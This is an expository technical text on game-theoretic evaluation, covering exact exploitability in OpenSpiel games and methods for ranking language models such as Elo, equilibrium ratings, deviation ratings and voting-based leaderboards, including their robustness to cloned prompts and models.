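Gambit computes exact or closely approximate equilibria, while OpenSpiel mostly provides learning algorithms that may not reach one. The two programs can exchange games. In the tutorial, Gambit loads Rock-Paper-Scissors from OpenSpiel and returns an equilibrium that plays each move with probability exactly 1/3. OpenSpiel can also load a one-card poker game built in Gambit and simulate play, but its reinforcement learning algorithms can't train on this kind of imported game.

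The tutorial also compares an equilibrium computed by Gambit with what agents learn. Two agents use Q-learning for 30,000 rounds of Tiny Hanabi, a small cooperative card game. The text describes one deal in which both agents played as the equilibrium prescribes and scored 10 points. In the run printed on the page, player 0 has the other card and chooses action 0, whereas the equilibrium prescribes action 1. Both players still score 10, so the agents may have learned a different equilibrium. One deal isn't enough to tell, but computing NashConv for the learned policies would show whether they form an equilibrium, because it covers every deal and doesn't depend on which equilibrium Gambit returned.

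### Exact exploitability in larger games

OpenSpiel saves researchers from having to write their own version of every game and baseline. Sharing code also keeps details consistent between studies, such as which bids are legal in Liar's Dice. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) call it the standard library for deep reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. They took PSRO and several other algorithms from it to reduce the risk of programming errors. After moving neural fictitious self-play to different software, they checked their version by reproducing OpenSpiel's results on Leduc poker.

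Exact exploitability requires a best response across the whole game, and few public programs could compute one for large games. Researchers therefore relied on small games like Leduc or on matches between agents, where cycles make the results hard to interpret. Rudolph and colleagues argue that small games test the wrong skill. To succeed in Leduc, an agent must learn precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen.

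Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a separate package that works with OpenSpiel and computes exact exploitability for five games. The games are a version of Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, or situations that a player can tell apart. The code avoids storing the whole game tree or payoff table, and each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half of NashConv, so readers must double their figures before comparing them with NashConv figures from other studies.

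They used the code to compare seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. Three were policy-gradient methods, which adjust a single policy directly towards higher reward. One of these, PPO, is a standard algorithm that researchers in this field had mostly treated as a weak baseline. None of the specialised methods beat the policy-gradient methods, and PSRO was largely uncompetitive. PSRO reached an equilibrium in some runs of one Hex game but not in others with the same settings. In direct matches, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, PSRO lost to PPO in every game, by average margins of 0.28 to 0.49.

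The comparison covers only the original PSRO, and each run had 10 million training steps. This limit puts PSRO at a disadvantage because it has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem every round. Early tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving with more training. Rudolph and colleagues also note that four of the five games are similar and that one of PSRO's many later variants might do better. Still, most of the evidence for preferring one PSRO solver to another comes from games about the size of Leduc, and exp-a-spiel now makes it practical to repeat those comparisons on games thousands of times larger.

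## Ranking language models by equilibrium and by voting

On Chatbot Arena, visitors submit prompts, two language models answer each one, and the better answer wins. Leaderboards of this kind rank the models with Elo's formula or with the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength γᵢ:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If we define the ratings as 400 log₁₀ γᵢ, this becomes Elo's formula from the first section. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, while a Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that best explain all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't affect the fit.

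Neither method accounts for which prompts the results come from. Suppose model X beats model Y on 80% of coding prompts, and Y beats X on 80% of writing prompts. If visitors submit equal numbers of each, the models tie. If three quarters of the prompts are about coding, X wins 65% of the time and leads by about 108 points. Anyone can submit a prompt any number of times, as *Deviation Ratings* points out, so a model's supporters could raise its rating by submitting many prompts of the kind it answers well. Redundant models also distort ratings, as in the earlier example where copies of one agent skewed Elo's forecast for a match between two others.

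### How ratings steer development

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulates what happens when developers compete for the top rating. Each model has a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tests a weighted mix of them. One model's margin over another on a prompt is the difference between their skill levels, weighted by that mix. In every round, a developer adds a new model that must rank first. The prompts stay fixed in one version of the simulation, while in the other, each round also adds whichever of 64 random candidate prompts best separates the existing models.

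In 32 trials with Elo ratings, the models specialised in whichever skills the first prompts happened to over-represent, and adding prompts made this worse. If three quarters of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, an extra point of coding skill raises a model's average margin by 0.75, compared with 0.25 for writing. Developers therefore work on coding. The models then differ most in coding, so coding prompts separate them best, and the next prompt is also about coding. When the simulation used equilibrium ratings instead, both models and prompts stayed varied.

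The simulation shows a mechanism but can't measure its strength, because real developers also have to satisfy customers. Specialising also isn't always a mistake. If three quarters of what people want from a model is coding, the average prompt is a sensible guide for developers.

### A game between prompts and models

The equilibrium ratings in that study come from a three-player game. The prompt player picks a prompt, and the king and the rebel each pick a language model to answer it.

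- The king's payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the king's answer.
- The prompt player earns the size of that payoff, whoever wins, and so looks for prompts that separate the two models.
- The rebel earns the opposite of the king's payoff, but gets −1 for picking the same model as the king.

Without the last rule, both could settle on the same model, leaving the prompt player with no models to tell apart. A model's rating is what the king would gain by always using it instead of following the equilibrium, and it can't be above zero. If the equilibrium earns the king 0.2 and always using model M would earn 0.05, M's rating is −0.15.

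A three-player game like this can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It uses the limiting logit equilibrium, an idea from the 1990s. Each player i starts from a spread-out distribution tᵢ and then lets payoffs influence its choices more and more:

xᵢ(a) is proportional to tᵢ(a) × e^(uᵢ(a)/τ)

Here uᵢ(a) is the payoff to strategy a against the other players' current choices, and τ is a temperature. When τ is very high, payoffs hardly affect the players' choices. In almost every game, these choices trace a path to a single equilibrium as τ falls towards zero.

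The usual starting point gives every strategy the same probability, which makes the path sensitive to copies. With one copy of prompt A and nine of prompt B, A starts at 10% instead of 50%, and the path may lead to a different equilibrium. The study therefore introduces affinity entropy, a measure of spread that treats strategies with similar payoffs as partly the same. With exact copies and the study's settings, it works out as

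1 − Σ (total weight of each group of copies)²

This is the Gini impurity from an earlier section, applied to groups of copies. It is highest when every group has equal weight, so A starts at 50% no matter how many copies of B there are.

The rebel's penalty leaves a gap in this protection. If someone enters a copy of the king's model under another name, the rebel can pick the copy and avoid the penalty. The copy and the original then have different payoffs, so the guarantee for exact copies doesn't apply. The experiments added copies of prompts but not of models.

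### Results on Arena-Hard

The study tested the method on 17 language models from 2024 or earlier, using Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts that its creators chose to separate leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places.

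The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. With 250 copies, its Elo rank fell sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Equilibria chosen with ordinary entropy did not give stable rankings, so affinity entropy was needed. In a further test, the researchers randomly changed the copies' payoffs by up to 0.01. Adding up to 1,000 of these near-copies shifted the equilibrium ranking only slightly. The similarity measure was set so narrowly that it would have counted most of them as distinct, so this stability probably came from the equilibrium itself, which gives weight only to prompts that separate the strongest models.

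The ranking of the models is less informative than these stability tests because Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own answers. According to the study, the results are not an objective assessment of the models.

The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of equilibrium. The game has 80 equilibria in which every player sticks to one choice, so in each of them a single prompt and a single rebel model determine all the ratings. The king is one of three models, depending on the equilibrium. The researchers also computed 128 mixed equilibria, including the one their method selects, and each gave different ratings. The selected equilibrium was the least risky for players who couldn't agree on which one to play. That is a reasonable basis for choosing it, but a different rule could produce a different leaderboard from the same data.

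The method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware. Filling in the table may limit its scale more than computation does, since comparing every pair of 40 models once on each of 10,000 prompts takes 7.8 million judgments.

### Deviation ratings

In 2022, Marris and others proposed rating each strategy in a game with any number of players by its expected payoff at an equilibrium, or by the probability that it is played there. They used Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Adding a copy of a strategy could change these ratings, because a selection rule such as maximum entropy would then give a different equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings*, from 2025, avoids this problem by not selecting an equilibrium.

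It starts from the coarse correlated equilibria of an earlier section, in which no player gains by committing to a single strategy in advance. For a joint distribution σ over profiles, player p's gain from committing to strategy a′ is

δₚ(a′) = Σ σ(a) × [Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a)]

where Gₚ is the player's payoff, a is the profile that σ draws, and a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it. The ratings then come from a repeated calculation:

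1. Find the distributions that make the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Some strategies can't get below that level. Give them this gain as their rating, and hold it fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every one has a rating.

Step 1 is a linear program. A coarse correlated equilibrium always exists, so neither the largest gain nor any rating is ever above zero.

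In the earlier example with models X and Y, two players each pick a model, and a third, the prompt player, picks coding or writing. If the models differ, the player whose model specializes in the chosen task earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the other model player loses 0.6, and the prompt player earns 0.6. If the models are the same, all three earn 0.

Coding and writing prompts separate X from Y equally well, so the prompt player never gains or loses by switching. The largest gain therefore can't go below zero, and both kinds of prompt get a rating of 0. In the second round, only the models remain. In the best distribution, coding and writing prompts are equally likely, and both model players use the specialist for whichever prompt comes up. A player who always used X would do 0.6 worse on writing prompts, which come up half the time, so X's gain is −0.3. Y's is also −0.3. No distribution can bring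 the larger gain below −0.3, because the two gains never add up to less than −0.6. Both models therefore get a rating of −0.3.

If seven copies of the coding prompt are added to the table, the best distributions still give coding half the weight, split among the copies in any way. X and Y still tie, whereas a plain average over the prompts would put X well ahead.

The ratings are unique because each gain is an average under σ. A linear program has only one optimal value, so the level in step 1 is unique. If one optimal distribution puts a strategy's gain below that level, any blend of it with another optimal distribution also puts that gain below the level. The set of stuck strategies is therefore uniquely determined. At least one strategy must be stuck, because otherwise a blend of optimal distributions would put every gain below the minimum level found in step 1. Several distributions may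 remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings.

The proof of clone invariance is similar. A copy adds a condition identical to the original's and new profiles in which someone plays the copy. Moving weight between the original and the copy doesn't change anyone's gain, so distributions can achieve the same gains as before. The ratings depend only on those gains, so they stay the same.

In a two-player zero-sum game with one equilibrium, a deviation rating is the Nash average minus the value of the game. With several equilibria, the methods can differ. In the earlier example with two evenly matched winners, adding a copy of the weaker one raised the loser's Nash average from −1.5 to −1.33. The loser's deviation rating is −2 with or without the copy, because the procedure makes each gain as low as possible.

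The study applied the method to August 2024 data from LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. Two players picked models, a third picked a task, and the payoffs were differences in score. Elo and the plain average gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings tied four models for first place: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on some task that separated the leaders, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The tie is useful to a researcher asking whether one model dominates, but a customer choosing a model would have to look at the individual tasks.

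Having two model players also changes which tasks affect the ranking. When a single task player tries to minimise the agents' scores, as in Nash averaging, it favours tasks that every agent finds hard. The prompt player in the three-player game avoids tasks that every agent fails, because they don't distinguish one agent from another. On Atari scores from 2015 to 2022, humans ranked 18th by plain average but 7th by deviation rating in the three-player game, because they did relatively well on games that most programs found difficult.

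### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues use a pentathlon to illustrate the voting methods from the section on Nash averaging. Each of the pentathlon's five unrelated events produces a ranking of the agents.

| Number of events | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three of the five, so it is the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other head to head. Counting first places ties A and C at two each. The Borda count, which awards two points for first place and one for second, also ties them, at six points each. Elo ties them as well, because each wins six of its ten comparisons.

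If we add a copy of B that always finishes just behind B, the Borda count, with three points for first place, gives A ten points and C nine. Elo also puts A ahead. C is still the Condorcet winner, and maximal lotteries, the zero-sum game of vote margins described earlier, still selects it with certainty. Voting methods can ignore copies of agents in this way, but they still count repeated tasks. If one of the two events that A won counts twice, A and C tie head to head at three events each.

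If a voting method picks the same winner on two separate sets of tasks, it should also pick that winner on the combined set. No deterministic method can guarantee this property, called population consistency, and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries satisfies both by returning probabilities instead of a fixed winner. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and solve the game again for the remaining agents.

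On AgentBench, a 2023 test of 25 language models on eight tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner. With GPT-4 removed, Claude was the Condorcet winner among the remaining models, and the pattern continued through sixth place. Two weaker models then shared a level. Nash averaging put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the only task in which GPT-4 didn't come first, and ranked GPT-4 equal to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

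Voting also works for games with many players. Lanctot and colleagues treated each of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, as one vote. They ranked the players using most of the games and tested the ranking on the rest. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents a player beats head to head, predicted finishing orders better than Elo, though the Borda count did worse. An equilibrium method would have needed a table with over 10³³ profiles for the 52,958 players.

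Soft Condorcet Optimization, a more recent voting method, gives each agent a numerical rating, as Elo does. It aims for the ranking that disagrees with the votes on as few pairs as possible. In the pentathlon, the order C, A, B has five disagreements and A, C, B has six. The number of disagreements jumps as the ratings change, so the method minimizes a smooth approximation by gradient descent. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, the best ratings under this approximation always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

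All the voting methods ignore how large a win is within a task, so a model that wins three of five tasks by one point and loses the other two by fifty is still the Condorcet winner.

| Method | Exact copies of a model | Exact copies of a prompt or task | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, Bradley–Terry | Can reorder the others | Add weight | Some games linking all the models |
| Maximal lotteries | No effect on which other models win | Add votes | Comparisons between every pair |
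| Soft Condorcet Optimization | A Condorcet winner among the others stays first | Add votes | Rankings, which may be partial |
| Equilibrium with affinity entropy | No guarantee, because of the rebel's penalty | No effect | Every pair on every prompt |
| Deviation ratings | No effect | No effect | Every pair on every prompt, or every model's score |

### Finding a ranking with limited data

These guarantees don't cover how quickly a method finds a good ranking from noisy results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, from January 2026, tests this. At each step, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and outputs a ranking.

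The simulated tests use eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task has its own ranking of the agents, which usually differs from the true ranking by a few swaps. The clone test adds eight near-copies, each right next to its original in every task's ranking, and checks whether the algorithms still put the original eight in order. A third test draws scores from published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error over 10,000 steps, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The error depends mostly on how many of the true top three an algorithm misses.

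| Method | Simulated | With eight near-copies | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all data | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.241 |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging is for a version that updates after every sample. On the clone test, that version had a much lower error than the version in the table, at 0.019.

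Elo did better on the clone test than maximal lotteries and the main version of Nash averaging, although both of those have theoretical protection against clones and Elo has none. The test is fairly mild because it copies agents at random, whereas someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard would copy the most damaging ones. Some of the extra error is also unrelated to cloning, because sixteen agents make 120 pairs instead of 28, which leaves each pair with less than a quarter of the data.

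The results also depend on how the true ranking is defined. In the simulations it is the consensus from which the tasks vary, so methods that treat all tasks equally have an advantage. Nash averaging concentrates on the tasks that are hardest for the agents, which may be far from the consensus. For Atari, the true ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements with the 57 games. This is almost exactly what Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find, so its lead there is unsurprising. The plain average's collapse on Atari is a more useful warning, because it reflects the fact that averaging works well only when scores on different tasks are comparable.

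### Why leaderboards still use a single strength

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) describes how Game Arena ranks 39 language models from 147,015 matches in ten games. Game Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the matches and weights each match by 1/N, where N is the number of matches played in that game. The 29,932 poker matches therefore count as much in total as the 8,838 chess matches. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356.

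One reason to use a single strength for each model is that it can be estimated even when some results are missing. Only 28 of the 39 models have played poker. Six models retired before playing all the newer ones, so 293 matchups, counted separately for each game, were never played. A Bradley–Terry fit can compare two models through their shared opponents, but an equilibrium calculation needs a number in every cell of the payoff table. Chatbot Arena has far larger gaps because only two models answer each prompt, so *Deviation Ratings* used LiveBench instead.

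The ratings also stay fairly stable as the population grows. When 16 new models joined Game Arena, no existing model with an unchanged set-up moved more than one place relative to the others. Nash averages are not reliably stable in this way, as the Atari results with and without human players showed.

People can also use a rating difference to predict results. Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to an expected score of 59%, averaged over the ten games. The 95% confidence intervals are about 14 points wide on average and separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models. Equilibrium methods, by contrast, often report a tie for first place.

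Because the games have equal weights, extra matches of poker don't give poker more influence on the ranking. Equal weights don't correct for overlap between games, however. Five of the ten are board games in which both players see everything, so these have half the total weight, and a sixth would raise their share to 55%. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* acknowledges this limitation and compares its ranking with those from six other ways of combining the games. Each alternative reverses the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models and keeps at least four of the top five. The choice of method evidently matters little when a few models are better at nearly everything.

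The mix of tasks matters more for specialists. In the first release of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same ratings, 247 and 243. Opus had won their matches in every board game except chess, while Sol had won at poker and bargaining. More board games would have favoured Opus, just as more coding prompts favour X. The leaderboard therefore also publishes separate ratings for each game and a profile of each model's skills.

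The fit assumes that one strength per model explains the results in every game. The scheduler gives closely matched pairs nearly all their allotted matches, and very unequal pairs only about 15% of theirs. This saves money without distorting the ratings if the assumption holds, but if there are cycles, the ratings partly depend on which pairs the scheduler chose.

Simple scores are easiest to defend when the organisers control the data. Game Arena's staff choose the games and its scheduler decides who plays whom, so nobody can skew the scores by adding many copies of a favourable match-up. A site that accepts prompts from anyone lacks this protection, so the equilibrium methods' invariance to copies would be more useful there. But these methods can't use such a site's data until many more models have answered each prompt.
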